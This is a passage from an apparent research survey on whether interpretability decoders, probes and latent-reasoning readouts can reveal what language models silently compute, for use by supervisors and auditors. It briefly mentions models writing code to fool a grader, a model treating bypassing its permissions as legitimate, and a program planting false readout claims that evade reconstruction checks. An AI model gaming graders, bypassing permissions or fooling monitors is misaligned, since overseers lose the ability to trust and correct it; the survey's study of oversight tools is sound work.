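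The reward also made the outputs worse in other ways. The inverter identified the patient's sex 96% of the time before the reward and 70% afterwards, the same rate the answering model achieved with no text. With Qwen3-4B as the inverter, the share of highly repetitive outputs rose from under 2% to 37%.

AVPO is text inversion by design, so even a perfect inverter would say nothing about what the model had concluded from the text.

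### Making the target model easier to read

Dingeto's method, RECAP, changes the target model instead of the decoder. It grew out of experiments with small artificial stories and marketplace scenes. A program filled in every detail of these texts, so the researcher knew exactly what each one contained.

Ordinary NLA training produced private codes in all five of these experiments, with the reconstruction depending on certain wordings even though they were false. One code used a scene detail that the target model had not yet reached, so the readout could not have been describing it. To confirm that the codes were private, Dingeto switched to a reconstructor that had never trained with the verbalizer. The share of claims about the coded details that affected the reconstruction fell from 53–89% to 8–23%, while true claims kept their effect.

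Two simpler ways of changing the target model failed. Training its activations to resemble their own reconstructions removed details that a probe could previously detect. Relying on a fixed probe during further training failed because the model's representations shifted, and the probe's accuracy fell to nearly chance within 1,500 steps.

RECAP trains the target model together with small linear predictors that try to read chosen facts from its activations. The training minimizes

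*L*(language) + *w* · *L*(predictors),

where the first term measures how badly the model predicts the next token, the second measures how badly the predictors read the chosen facts, and *w* sets their relative importance. The model therefore learns to keep those facts in a readable form. To make sure that the information was available to other decoders too, Dingeto tested the results with new probes and new NLAs.

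In the artificial scenes, new probes recovered the chosen facts every time, new NLAs decoded them into words almost perfectly, and no private codes appeared. Ordinary language prediction got slightly worse, equivalent to lowering the probability of the correct next token by about 0.1%.

The results were weaker on Pythia-160M, a real but very small language model. With 64 chosen words, new probes detected which ones were present with an AUC of 0.97–0.99, up from 0.77–0.80. RECAP lowered the next token's probability by about 1%, though the true reduction could have been zero. Even though probes could read the information easily, a new verbalizer stated the chosen content correctly only 44–46% of the time, compared with nearly 0% without RECAP.

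The probe can still help check the verbalizer. On Pythia, it distinguished true claims from false ones with an AUC of 0.96, compared with 0.82 without RECAP. Dingeto also had a program insert false claims into readouts while keeping their reconstruction scores high. The program avoided about 87% of the penalty that these claims would otherwise have caused, so the reconstruction score was a poor way to detect them. The RECAP probe still detected them with an AUC of 0.95, while a probe on the ordinary model did no better than chance. The program could alter the readouts but not the activations.

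RECAP lowers the next token's probability more as the list of facts grows. With 512 chosen words, the predictors at first predicted "absent" for nearly everything, since most of the words are rare. Giving more weight to the rare cases fixed this, but the reduction in the next token's probability rose to between 13% and 18%. Developers would also have to choose the facts before training, so the method could not make a model's unexpected thoughts readable.

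## Do the decoders add anything to what the text already shows?

An accurate readout is of little use if a supervisor could have learned the same thing by reading the conversation. Most decoders are themselves capable language models, so they can answer correctly without reading what the target model worked out. They can recover the words near an activation and reason from those, or use general knowledge.

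In the moons example, an oracle might report a conflict in the model between Jupiter and Saturn. The activation may have encoded both planets. But the oracle could also have recovered the words "teacher", "Jupiter" and "moons" from the vector, and inferred the conflict because it had learned elsewhere that Saturn has the most moons.

A decoder can still add something when the text doesn't establish a fact, or when a reader misses some of what the text implies.

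### Answers that need no activations

In tests by Li and colleagues, Llama 3.1 8B answered questions about currencies, athletes and products as well from the input text as a trained decoder did from the activations. Ministral 8B did better from the text alone, averaging 68%, compared with 61% for the trained decoder and 27% for Patchscopes.

Li and colleagues also showed that a model given the activations from every position can reproduce the prompt almost word for word. Its reconstructions scored 95 out of 100 on BLEU, which measures how many word sequences two texts share, while the best reconstructions from a single activation scored 13. In one example, the model correctly recovered the date May 2, 2003 from all the activations but produced September 23, 2003 from only one.

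When Llama answered the factual questions from the full reconstructions, it averaged 64%, the same as the trained decoder. A decoder could therefore get its score by recovering the prompt internally and then answering from that text. The experiment shows only that the usual tests can't rule this out. It doesn't prove that decoders work this way.

NLA training may encourage copying. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing point out that an NLA could satisfy its training objective by repeating the source text. They trained one version on activations from 12 consecutive positions, and its readouts copied an average of 11.2 tokens in a row, compared with 2.8 for an ordinary NLA. Copying the nearby words would be enough to get most of this NLA's score, since a reconstructor given only the last 12 tokens of the source text, with no readout, reached an FVE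 of 0.64, against about 0.8 for the NLA.

### When the decoder and the target know different things

General knowledge is harder to rule out as the source of a decoder's answer, because the decoder usually starts as a copy of its target and has learned the same facts. Li and colleagues avoided this by training only the target model on biographies of 72 invented people. The decoder then received activations from a sentence such as "My name is Mohammad Aziz" and had to name the person's country.

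When the facts suited the names, so that Aziz came from Pakistan, a decoder trained with Pan and colleagues' method named the right country 72% of the time. When the researchers shuffled the facts, its accuracy fell to 3%. But 94% of its answers still matched the country that suited the name, so they were evidently based on the name. In another version, with invented names and facts such as Gravos Brixuna from Veloria, both the decoder and Patchscopes got every question wrong, but the target model completed sentences about these people correctly 50% to 92% of the time, depending on the kind of fact.

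Those zeros may understate what the decoders can do. A sentence that contains only someone's name gives a model no reason to retrieve that person's favorite drink, so the activations may not have held the facts. In a follow-up with 200 invented people and at most ten possible answers per question, even a linear probe was right only 18% to 38% of the time. Activation oracles, which have much more varied training, did answer some questions about shuffled biographies correctly, so a decoder can recover some facts that it couldn't have guessed.

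In a more troubling reverse experiment, Li and colleagues trained a decoder on the invented world and used it to read an ordinary Llama, which had not been trained on facts about these people. A faithful decoder should have scored zero, but this one answered between 12% and 45% of the questions correctly, depending on the kind of fact. Lucky guesses among a few possible answers explain part of this, but anyone who trusted the readouts would have wrongly concluded that Llama knew these facts.

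A leading question can also override the activation. In one case, the text was about a New Zealand fifty-cent coin, but the question included the remark that the official currency must be the shekel, and the decoder answered that it was. The decoder correctly answered "the New Zealand dollar" when the question only suggested the forint.

### The same words with a different state behind them

A stricter test keeps the words fixed and changes the target model's situation. One team ran such a test on an activation oracle for Qwen3-32B, a larger relative of the models above. Bauer and colleagues later tried to address that team's criticisms of activation oracles.

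The team asked the oracle 77 questions about Qwen's written reasoning on 33 problems, and a judging model rated 49.4% of the answers vague or generic. These vague answers make text inversion hard to detect. If the text mentions modular arithmetic and the oracle says the model is unsure about modular arithmetic, the oracle may have detected real uncertainty or only picked up the topic from the text.

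To separate these possibilities, the team wrote 25 problems in two versions, one complete and one with a necessary fact missing. They found 54 neutral stretches of text, such as "That means we only need to", that appeared in Qwen's reasoning on both versions. The oracle gave the same verdict on both versions in 53 of the 54 cases. It never identified the missing fact, and it reported missing information 59% of the time when nothing was missing. When the team asked the oracle for the answers to arithmetic problems before Qwen had given them, it kept producing 10 and 12, even when the right answer was 138 or −8369.

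Another test showed that oracles can answer from general knowledge. Qwen avoids or misstates certain facts that the Chinese government censors, and the team asked oracles what it was hiding. The oracles revealed some of these facts, but sometimes they revealed more when they received no activations. They had started as copies of Qwen, so they had learned the same facts, and their training had apparently weakened the censorship.

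A little of the oracle's performance remained after these checks. The team examined about 2,300 points where Qwen was about to change its approach to a problem and asked the oracle why. About 10% of the answers were correct and specific. After the team removed cases that a language model could answer from the preceding text, about 5% were left.

### Predicting what an edit would change

Several developers of activation oracles and NLAs have since compared both with just reading the text. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) introduced CHIVE, a system that finds odd behavior in real conversations and edits the prompts to identify the cause.

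In one conversation, Gemma-3-27B was asked to explain a script containing a function called randomNum(max, min). The function multiplies a random fraction by the first number, rounds down and adds the second, so randomNum(10, 2) returns a number from 2 to 11. Gemma's explanation gave the range as 2 to 9, and 26 of 30 responses misstated the range. When an investigating agent renamed the parameters "a" and "b", only 1 of 30 responses repeated the mistake, which showed that the original names had caused it.

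Karvonen and colleagues turned such experiments into claims that a particular edit would change how often a behavior occurs. They counted a claim as true if the edit changed the rate by at least 50 percentage points and as false if it changed the rate by 15 or less. An agent read the transcript and estimated the probability that the claim was true. In other runs, the agent could also consult one tool up to five times: an activation oracle, an NLA, or a sparse autoencoder, which breaks an activation down into a list of labeled features. The agent could not edit anything, since that would amount to running the experiment.

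The table shows the AUCs for 1,294 claims about Gemma.

| Predicting agent | Transcript only | With oracle | With NLA | With sparse autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.814 | 0.810 | 0.808 | 0.812 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.819 | 0.810 | 0.812 | 0.809 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.793 | 0.784 | 0.654 | 0.746 |

No tool helped any of the agents, and the NLA and the sparse autoencoder made Gemini perform significantly worse. The tools also didn't help when the target was Qwen3-8B or when the agent could consult them more often. Claude Fable 5 spent a night optimizing the prompts and settings for each tool, but that didn't help either.

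The readouts usually included both the feature that the edit changed and the behavior, but the transcript already showed both. The readouts almost never contained a statement that one caused the other. A judging model found an explicit statement of the cause in the NLA readouts for only three of 479 true claims (0.6%). Weaker clues appeared for 47% of true claims and 30% of false ones, but when Karvonen and colleagues added these clues to the predictions from the transcript, the AUC changed by only 0.001.

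The agents did use the readouts, but were sometimes misled by them. In one conversation about the streaming site Twitch, a user asked what goals streamers set, and Gemma looked up a channel called "xqc" that the user had never mentioned. Gemma had copied the name from the default setting of an unrelated tool. The NLA's readouts at that point were about famous streamers, and xqc is one. Given these readouts, the agent wrongly concluded that changing the default would make no difference, though it had answered correctly from the transcript alone.

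Some researchers defend these tools as a source of hypotheses to test by other means. Karvonen and colleagues doubt that the tools were needed to produce the hypotheses so far. They described four behaviors that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had explained with interpretability tools, including the planned rhyme in the couplet, but left out the causes. Two older Claude models then guessed the causes. In every case, the published explanation was among a model's first three guesses at least 60% of the time. The researchers who wrote the descriptions already knew the answers, which may have made guessing easier. Readouts could still be useful for scanning many transcripts for something odd, which this comparison did not test.

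The behaviors in CHIVE are also simpler than those that worry auditors. In a blog post about the results, Karvonen and colleagues suggest that behavior such as writing code to fool a grader may be more clearly represented in the activations than a coding mistake. Auditors also tend to ask what a model believed, not which edit would have changed its behavior, but such beliefs often matter because of what they imply about causes. If a readout suggests that a model considered it legitimate to bypass its permissions, this is reassuring only if the model would not have bypassed them without that belief. Karvonen and colleagues recommend treating causal claims from these tools only as suggestive evidence.

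### Where readouts beat the text

The best evidence that readouts can add something comes from Bazzani and Mossing. They collected 901 blog posts by writers in three age groups, 996 prose excerpts from three periods between 1700 and 1920, and 849 English essays by writers with nine different native languages. They removed any document that stated or directly implied the answer. Qwen3-8B then guessed the writer's age group, period or native language, either from the document or from NLA readouts of its own activations at four to eight random positions in the document. They worded each question in 32 ways, and for almost every wording Qwen was more accurate with the readouts than with the document.

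These traits help a model predict the next word, so Qwen may infer them as it reads. But the training that turned it into a chat assistant probably never taught it to report them, so Bazzani and Mossing call this knowledge latent. This could explain why a model does better with a description of its own activations than with the text that produced them.

Claude Opus 4.8 was much more accurate than Qwen when both had only the text, which leaves less for the readouts to add. The documents evidently contained clues that Qwen could not fully use when asked. For a small model, a supervisor could have a stronger model read the text instead of using readouts. That isn't an option when the target is itself among the strongest models available, so readouts might be more useful in that case, but these experiments don't test that.

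The readouts may also contain knowledge from the verbalizer's training rather than from Qwen's activations. The NLA's warm start used descriptions by Claude Sonnet 4.6, a far more capable model than Qwen, and the verbalizer might have learned from them how to infer a writer's background from a few recovered words. To test this, another copy of Qwen could be trained on the same descriptions, with the text as its input instead of activations. If that copy did as well from the documents as Qwen did from the readouts, the advantage would have come from the training. Bazzani and Mossing do not report such a comparison.

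Text inversion can't explain another of their results. They added vectors for 58 concepts to Qwen's activations while it read unrelated documents, and the NLA got better at mentioning the added concepts over most of its training. The concepts were absent from the text, so the verbalizer must have read them from the activations. However, each added vector was as long as a typical activation at that layer, and a model's own thoughts may produce a much weaker signal. When the team that tested Qwen3-32B added a "pirate" vector at a lower strength, the oracle detected a change that a language model reading Qwen's output did not.

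### Testing one claim properly

Suppose that a decoder is applied to the activation just before "Jupiter" in the moons example and outputs "Going along with the teacher's answer." To test whether such readouts add anything to the text, researchers would need many similar prompts. The model should switch to "Saturn" in half of them when the teacher's remark is removed, and answer "Jupiter" either way in the rest. All the transcripts contain a teacher, a wrong answer and a model that agrees, so a decoder that only recovers the text would output descriptions of deference for both halves.

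A strong model should judge the same transcripts without the decoder's readouts. It may do better than chance, for example by identifying questions the target model would probably get wrong anyway, so only an improvement on its score is evidence that the decoder adds information. The decoder should also be tested with no activation and with one from an unrelated conversation. If it still reports deference to a teacher, the answer came from the wording of the question or from the decoder's default tendencies.

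General knowledge needs a separate check, because a decoder that has learned about Saturn's moons may produce readouts that reflect its own knowledge instead of the target's. Researchers could teach a copy of the target that Jupiter has the most moons and leave the decoder unchanged. The copy would then answer "Jupiter" because it had learned that, so the readouts should no longer describe deference.

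If the decoder fails, a linear probe on the same activations can help to show whether the information was there to find.

Denamganaï's hint experiment combined several of these controls, and a probe detected information that the NLA's readouts missed. Once Denamganaï removed a shortcut based on which answers were correct, little of this information appeared in the text of an activation oracle or the logit lens either. Bazzani and Mossing ran a similar test on Qwen3-8B, and none of their improvements to NLA training raised the score. They suggest that activations may hold little information about what a model would have done otherwise. That may be true of Qwen3-8B, but the activations of the two models Denamganaï tested did contain the information, and the decoders failed to report it.

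## Can the decoders recover reasoning steps that a model never writes down?

Decoders could add the most when a model reasons silently, because the text then shows none of the reasoning. Researchers have tested decoders on single intermediate words such as "iron", on the steps behind math answers, and on whether a hint changed an answer. The decoders often recover the intermediate word, but they recover only fragments of the math steps and almost nothing about the hint's effect.

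### Where a silent step would be

A decoder can report "iron" only if the model holds it in some readable form before it outputs "Fe". *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper* gives a reason to expect that it does. Layers pass their results on through the residual stream, so if a later layer uses the result of an earlier step, that result should be there, probably as a direction.

In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues make the bolder claim that language models have a small set of representations they can report and reason with, on top of a much larger volume of automatic processing. They argue that this works similarly to the brain as described by global workspace theory in neuroscience. According to that theory, the brain does most of its processing unconsciously and makes a small part of it widely available. People can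 describe that part, control it and use it for deliberate reasoning, as Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) explains. Gurnee and colleagues take no position on whether the similarity has anything to do with subjective experience.

The researchers used the J-lens, which has one vector per vocabulary token at each layer, to find the workspace. In the middle layers of Claude models, only about 25 concepts were active at a time. They accounted for less than 10% of the variance in the activations but had a large effect on reasoning. When the researchers asked how many legs the animal that spins webs has, Claude answered 8. After they swapped the vector for "spider" with the one for "ant", it answered 6. Across 50 two-step prompts, such swaps redirected 54% to 70% of the answers.

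Removing the ten most active J-lens vectors at every position had little effect on classifying a text or finding an answer in a passage, but it severely impaired multi-step reasoning. On math problems, the removal hurt Claude's performance much less when it could write out its steps.

These experiments are good evidence that some unwritten reasoning steps exist as separate, usable concepts. The researchers concede that a well-practiced behavior might bypass the workspace, in which case a decoder that reads the workspace would miss it.

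### Finding the missing word

Blank and colleagues built WorkspaceBench (2026) to test whether decoders can find unwritten reasoning steps in Qwen3.6-27B. According to Denamganaï, each task's design determines a target, such as "iron" in the atomic-number prompt. The researchers kept a question only if Qwen answered it correctly more than 80% of the time without a chain of thought and neither the prompt nor Qwen's continuation named the target. A decoder therefore can't find the target by copying nearby words.

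The comparison included NLAs, the logit lens, the tuned lens and *Oracle Lens*, a copy of Qwen fine-tuned to list the phrases an activation encodes, most important first. Oracle Lens can return a whole name, such as "Adam Smith", where a token lens would give fragments. Blank and colleagues read the logit lens at many layers and had a language model turn the tokens into concepts. This made the single-token lenses much more competitive than raw token lists would have been.

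The NLAs recovered much of the targeted content, but nearly every readout also contained at least one claim that the text contradicted. This does not mean that most of the claims were false. Still, someone who didn't already know that the answer was "iron" would have to pick it out from among the errors. Blank and colleagues conclude that people should put little confidence in the claims they can't check if the ones they can check are largely false.

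A language model that read only the prompt also did well, as expected, because the researchers had chosen many of the tasks by working out from the prompt what Qwen would need to think of. A decoder could likewise recover "atomic number 26" from the activation and infer "iron" itself.

A more convincing test would use cases where the model takes an unexpected step, most of which the 80% rule excludes. If Qwen confused iron with cobalt and answered "Co", a decoder that read the activation should report "cobalt", while one that relied on the prompt would still report "iron".

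### The working behind a math answer

Hu and Greenblatt (2026) gave Qwen2.5-7B, Gemma-3-27B and Llama-3.3-70B about 900 competition math problems that were hard enough to produce many wrong answers. Roughly 600 came from American middle schools and 300 from Hungarian high schools. The models had to answer immediately. Each prompt included ten examples and stated the problem five times, which improved the answers slightly. The released NLA for each model described the activation at the last token before the answer, and a language model graded the description.

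Gemma solved 15% of the problems and Llama 18%, so many of their answers may have been guesses. The table covers the 123 easiest problems, and each model solved 45 of them.

| What the readout contains | Gemma, right answers | Gemma, wrong answers | Llama, right answers | Llama, wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model's answer, possibly among others | 84% | 47% | 78% | 38% |
| The model's answer, clearly singled out | 42% | 0% | 44% | 10% |
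| At least a hint of working that could lead to it | 76% | 14% | 60% | 21% |
| Something like a chain of thought | 16% | 1% | 16% | 0% |

The readouts for Qwen2.5-7B were much worse. One of the best readouts came from Gemma, on a question about the slope of the line through (6, 9) and (−1, −5). It contained the slope formula, the intermediate value 14/7 and the answer, 2, along with some irrelevant material.

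The readouts are much better when the answer is right, which is suspicious. If the verbalizer can recover the problem and guess the answer, it can invent steps that connect them, and this is easier for a correct answer than for a wrong one. But right answers also tend to come from easier problems, where the model is more likely to have done some real reasoning.

An auditor would most want to know how a model went wrong. Among Gemma's 763 wrong answers on the full set, only two readouts gave reasonable grounds to think a particular mistake had produced the answer. One of the two problems asks for the smallest positive integer *n* for which 2ⁿ + 1 and 2ⁿ − 1 are both composite. The correct answer is 6, but Gemma answered 561. According to the readout, Gemma was looking for the smallest Carmichael number (a kind of composite number that passes a common test for primes), which is 561.

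Hu and Greenblatt edited the readout to be about powers of two, converted the change into a vector and added it to Gemma's activation. Gemma then answered 6. A control considerably weakened this evidence. On 65 problems that seemed suitable for such corrections, the edit made for each problem fixed 11 answers, and an edit made for a different, randomly chosen problem fixed 10, so disturbing the activation was apparently often enough to correct the answer. Claude Opus also guessed the Carmichael mistake easily without seeing the readout.

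The reconstruction scores also couldn't rule out that the decoder had invented the reasoning steps. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote fake readouts from the problem statements alone. A single fake was usually worse than the real readout, but the best of ten let the reconstructor rebuild the activation equally well.

When an activation oracle for Qwen3-8B received the activations over a problem's text, it could reliably produce fluent solutions that led to the right answer. It seemed to do so just as often when Qwen had got the problem badly wrong, so the oracle was evidently solving the problem itself. Oracles can also fail at simple predictions about what the target model will do next. In *Current activation oracles are hard to use*, an oracle received the tokens immediately before a response and had to predict whether the model would answer A or B. Its AUC was 0.55, barely better than guessing.

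NLAs may be too imprecise for this kind of work. One problem asks how many cans of soup at 24 cents each a person can buy for a dollar. Hu and Greenblatt varied the price and tried to rebuild the activation for each version from its readout. For all three NLAs, the error was larger than it would have been had they always guessed the average activation across versions, so the FVE on this set was below zero. Gemma's readouts still changed with the price, but Qwen's seemed not to.

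Qwen's NLA also did worse than the average vector when the problems were entirely different. Much of that error was an offset shared by all the problems. After the researchers corrected for it, more than three quarters of the reconstructions beat the average vector, so the NLA captured differences between problems, though not between prices.

### Whether a hint changed the answer

Denamganaï's hint experiment asks about a cause: whether the model would have given the same answer without the hint.

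Denamganaï took 100 questions from MMLU, a test of general knowledge, and 100 from WMDP, a test of hazardous knowledge. Qwen2.5-7B answered each with a single letter, once without a hint and once with each of four hints:

- a Stanford professor's opinion;
- a block of metadata that listed the answer;
- a piece of grading code that accepted only that answer;
- a message that the model had gained unauthorized access to the answer.

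Qwen chose a wrong option 15 to 35 percentage points more often when a hint pointed to it than without the hint.

In one example, Qwen answered B without a hint but D when the professor favored D, so the hint changed the answer. For the matching control, Denamganaï had the professor favor B, and Qwen again answered B.

Several automatic judges then received a readout of the activation just before the answer and two accounts of that answer, one that the hint drove it and one that it was the model's own. As in Denamganaï's lineups, the result is measured as a gain over a baseline in which the judge sees a readout from a different case. The test used 388 such pairs for Qwen and 630 for Gemma-3-12B.

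The judges could score well just by checking whether the hint was wrong, as the probe might have done. The hints that changed an answer always pointed to a wrong option and the controls usually pointed to the right one, so attributing the answer to the hint whenever the hint was wrong gives an AUC of 0.82 on MMLU. Denamganaï therefore also scored the judges on subsets in which every hint pointed to a wrong option.

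No judge gained more than 8% from reading the NLA's text, with or without the shortcut. DeepSeek, the strongest language model among the judges, gained nothing from Qwen's readouts on the subsets that excluded the shortcut. Judges gained at most 5% from the text of the logit lens or of Gemma's activation oracle. The readouts also did not show which of the four hints the prompt contained, although anyone could see this in the transcript. They described the question, its topic and the moment of answering, but never mentioned a hint.

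Linear probes on the same activations did separate the two kinds of case, more clearly for Gemma than for Qwen. The comparison is a little unfair to the NLAs, because a probe trains on labeled examples of this distinction. The probe might also detect something that accompanies being swayed, such as low confidence. If so, "unsure of the answer" would be a fair translation, but a judge looking for the influence of a hint might not recognize it. Denamganaï also read only one position. That position was the best of nine for the probe on Qwen, but a readout from elsewhere in the prompt might have mentioned the hint.

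DeepSeek gained more from the transcript than from the readouts. With the shortcut removed, it gained 17% on the larger subset from reading Qwen's transcript up to the answer, perhaps because a reader can judge how tempting a hint is. For Gemma the gain was only 4%, although Gemma's probe was more accurate. Gemma is therefore the clearer example of information that a probe can easily find in the activation but that is hard to find in the transcript or the readouts.

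*Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* describes a related test on Qwen3-8B. Each prompt has 31 MMLU questions. A black square marks the correct option in the first 30, so Qwen learns to pick the marked option, but in the last question the square marks a wrong one. When Qwen gets the last question wrong, a rerun without the misleading square shows whether it caused the error. A judge then tries to determine from the NLA's readout at the last square whether the square was the cause.

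Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had used similar prompts to ask whether the square marked correct answers, which is a fact about the text. The newer test concerns what Qwen would have done otherwise. Scores rose over the first 100 training steps, then stayed flat until training ended at step 500. However, the readout is taken at the square, before Qwen answers, and the influence may not yet have taken effect there. Denamganaï read the position just before the answer letter.

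### Why a step might be missing from a readout

Bazzani and Mossing consider three reasons useful information may be missing from an NLA's output, each of which calls for a different remedy: the activation doesn't contain the information, training doesn't reward the NLA for reporting it, or the NLA hasn't yet learned to report it.

If an activation doesn't contain the step, a better decoder won't recover it, but reading a different activation might. Denamganaï points out that one activation doesn't hold everything the model's later computation depends on, because the next layer can still use information from earlier positions. This probably mattered little in Hu and Greenblatt's experiment. They blocked most of the information the last token could get from the positions between the problem and the answer, and the effect was fairly small.

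The choice of layer may matter more. When Gemma was asked how many diagonals an octagon has, the readouts from layer 38 included the formula but not the answer, 20, which appeared in the readouts from layer 39. When Bazzani and Mossing added a concept to Qwen3-8B's activations at layer 12, their NLA mentioned the concept more reliably from layer 12 or 18 than from layer 24, the layer the NLA was trained on.

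They therefore built an NLA that receives 28 layers at once, and another that also receives a summary of the earlier positions. Neither improved the hint scores. Because of that result and the decoders' failure in CHIVE, Bazzani and Mossing suspect that the activations hold little of this information, but it could be present even if a decoder fails to report it.

The MATH test, named after a collection of competition problems, is evidence that training can fail to reward useful information. Qwen3-8B had to answer each problem immediately with a number. A judge checked whether the readout just before the answer mentioned a plausible technique, such as Vieta's formula, which relates an equation's coefficients to its solutions. Averaged over 12 training runs, the score rose steeply in the first 100 steps and then declined, while the reconstruction kept improving. Scores on a test of whether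 readouts revealed a book's historical period followed the same pattern.

Qwen did not change during this training. If the readouts at step 100 described techniques that were in its activations, those techniques were still there at step 500, but the readouts no longer included them. Bazzani and Mossing suggest that the NLA had replaced them with details that were more useful for reconstruction. Alternatively, the early readouts may have been guesses, since the judge accepted any technique that suited the problem and the answer, whether or not Qwen had used it.

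The small size of the workspace helps explain the lack of reward. If the concepts that carry silent reasoning account for less than 10% of the variance in an activation, an NLA could leave out all of them and still reach an FVE of 0.7. Information about whether a hint swayed the model's choice between two answers may account for even less of the variance and so barely affect the reward, even though it would matter a great deal to a supervisor.

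Scores for revealing a trained-in secret word and for mentioning added concepts rose for most of the 500 training steps, so the NLA was probably still learning to report that information from the vectors it received. The hint scores had stopped rising by step 100, so running the same training for longer is unlikely to improve them. For Denamganaï's two models, the probes make it unlikely that the vectors lacked information about the hint. The most plausible remaining explanation is that training did little to reward the released NLAs for mentioning it.

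## Can reasoning carried out in continuous vectors be read back?

Latent-reasoning models feed vectors back into themselves instead of writing out their steps. When small versions of these models are trained on written solutions, even a method as simple as the logit lens can often recover the steps of an arithmetic problem. But some vectors that decode to a sensible step have little or no effect on the answer. Almost all the evidence also comes from models far smaller than commercial ones.

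### How Coconut and CODI learn to reason without words

An ordinary model passes on only the token it chose, and everything else in its final vector drops out of the next input. Hao, Sukhbaatar and colleagues (2024), in *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space*, skip the token. In their method, Coconut (short for "chain of continuous thought"), the next input is

*e*(*x*) when the model is writing, and *h* when it is reasoning in vectors,

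where *x* is the token just chosen, *e*(*x*) is its starting vector and *h* is the final-layer activation itself.

Suppose Carmen takes 10 minutes to finish a crossword and 5 minutes to finish a sudoku, and she solves 3 crosswords and 8 sudokus. The written solution to how long she spends has three steps: 10 × 3 = 30, 5 × 8 = 40 and 30 + 40 = 70. Coconut learns to do without them in stages:

1. The model writes all three steps and then the answer.
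2. Two vectors take the place of "10 × 3 = 30", and the model writes the other two steps.
3. Four vectors take the place of the first two steps.
4. Six vectors take the place of all three, and the model writes only "70".

Training scores only the remaining text, so the vectors have to help predict that text but don't have to resemble the steps they replaced. The stages were essential. On GSM8K, which consists of grade-school math problems, a Coconut version of GPT-2 (a 2019 model with 124 million parameters) got 34.1% right. Without the stages, it got 14.4%, no better than the 16.5% of a model trained to answer immediately. GPT-2 trained to write out its steps got 42.9%.

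Shen, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *CODI*, train a single model to do two tasks at once. As the teacher, it learns to write the steps and the answer. As the student, it gets only the question, produces six vectors and then answers. Both tasks reach the phrase "The answer is:", and training pulls the student's activations at the colon toward the teacher's by reducing

average over all layers of |*h*(teacher) − *h*(student)|,

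where | | adds up the differences between the two vectors, number by number. If the teacher's activation is (2, 5) and the student's is (1, 3), the distance is 1 + 2 = 3.

For Carmen's problem, the teacher's input includes "10 × 3 = 30" and "5 × 8 = 40" before the colon, but not "30 + 40 = 70". With the last step included, the teacher could copy the 70, leaving little reasoning for the student to imitate. Including the last step lowered accuracy from 43.7% to 31.7%, and removing the matching term instead lowered it to 24.5%. The CODI version of GPT-2 nearly equaled the 44.1% that Shen and colleagues measured for written reasoning.

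### Looking for the expected steps

The vectors come from the final layer, where applying the logit lens is the same as running the model's own last step. In *Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?*, Dilgren and Wiegreffe (2026) applied the lens to a Coconut version of GPT-2 that answered Carmen's problem correctly.

| Position | Some of the ten highest-ranked tokens | Matching step |
|---|---|---|
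| First vector | 3, 10, 30 | The numbers in 10 × 3 |
| Second vector | 30, 20, 300 | 10 × 3 = 30 |
| Third vector | "whereas", "plus" | None |
| Fourth vector | 5, 8, 20 | The numbers in 5 × 8 |
| Fifth vector | 40, 44, 4 | 5 × 8 = 40 |
| Sixth vector | 30 | A number in 30 + 40 |
| State after the sixth vector | 70, 74, 370 | 30 + 40 = 70 |

The three results, 30, 40 and 70, each ranked first at their positions. CODI's vectors follow a similar pattern, with seemingly meaningless vectors between the intermediate results. When CODI's answer was right, Shen and colleagues found the expected intermediate results among the top five tokens for 97.1% of problems with one such result, 83.9% with two and 75.0% with three.

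Dilgren and Wiegreffe wrote a program that searches for whole solutions by working backward from the correct answer. It checks whether the numbers needed for the last step appear among the top ten tokens at earlier positions, then does the same for the steps that produced those numbers. For the Coconut version of GPT-2, it found the standard solution in 54% of correctly answered problems. The figure rose to 65% when any of several valid solutions counted, and to 93% when the program could also take numbers directly from the question. Three other models, including both CODI versions, reached 65% to 71% with the question's numbers allowed but only 8% to 17% without them, because their vectors mostly hold the results of steps and not the numbers that went into them.

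The program found solutions taken from unrelated problems of the same length only 2% to 8% of the time, even with five tries. The ten-token lists are therefore not so broad that it would find any solution it looked for.

When the model's answer was wrong, the program still found a correct solution in 24% to 36% of cases, though the vectors represented an incorrect one more strongly. Part of the gap between right and wrong answers comes from the method, which can start searching only if the correct answer is among the top ten tokens at the answer position. That is always true when the model answers correctly, but it was true for only about half of the wrong answers.

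A list of recovered numbers also seems to leave out something the model uses. Shen and colleagues trained ordinary GPT-2 to write only the kind of intermediate results they had decoded from CODI, such as "20, 7, 27". This model got 34.0% of problems right, or 35.7% with the operators included, compared with CODI's 43.7%.

### Decoding without a known solution

A supervisor usually has no correct solution to search for, so Dilgren and Wiegreffe designed a second method that starts from the vectors. It takes the highest-ranked whole number at a position, such as 30 at Carmen's second vector, and lists the calculations that could produce it from numbers in the question or nearby vectors. One candidate is 10 × 3. The method then changes a number in the question and reruns the model. If 10 × 3 is the right calculation, changing the crossword time from 10 minutes to 12 should make the same vector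 decode to 36. The method checks each candidate this way three times and links the steps that pass into a complete solution.

For the Coconut version of GPT-2, the method found a complete solution for 93% of correct answers when each step had to pass one check, 84% with two and 67% with all three. For wrong answers, the rate was up to 62 percentage points lower. Dilgren and Wiegreffe suggest that the model skips steps when it goes wrong. Their checks also rely on the model solving the edited problem in the same way and calculating correctly, which is less likely when it got the original wrong. Either way, the method works worst in the cases a supervisor would most want to understand, as NLAs did on silent math.

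The test covered 460 problems in which every number was different and fitted in a single token. It's hard to see how the method would extend beyond arithmetic, since one can't predict an exact new word from a changed premise in, say, an argument about a contract.

The checks show that a vector responds to the right number in the question, but not that the answer depends on the vector, and Dilgren and Wiegreffe don't claim that it does.

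### How a readable vector can do no work

When the model produces the answer, it can use both the question and the vectors. It could add the 30 and 40 held in Carmen's vectors, or work out 70 directly from the 10, 3, 5 and 8 in the question. In the second case, the vectors might still decode to 30 and 40 because the model had computed those numbers, even though nothing later used them.

Hao and colleagues tested Coconut on logic puzzles that chain together statements about invented categories, such as "every grimpus is a rorpus". The model has to find which of two categories Alex belongs to. When they made the model continue in words after one vector, the most likely next category was "lempus", with a probability of 0.33. After two vectors, it was "rorpus", at 0.87, which is on a different branch. They concluded that one vector can hold several branches at once and that Coconut searches them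 in parallel.

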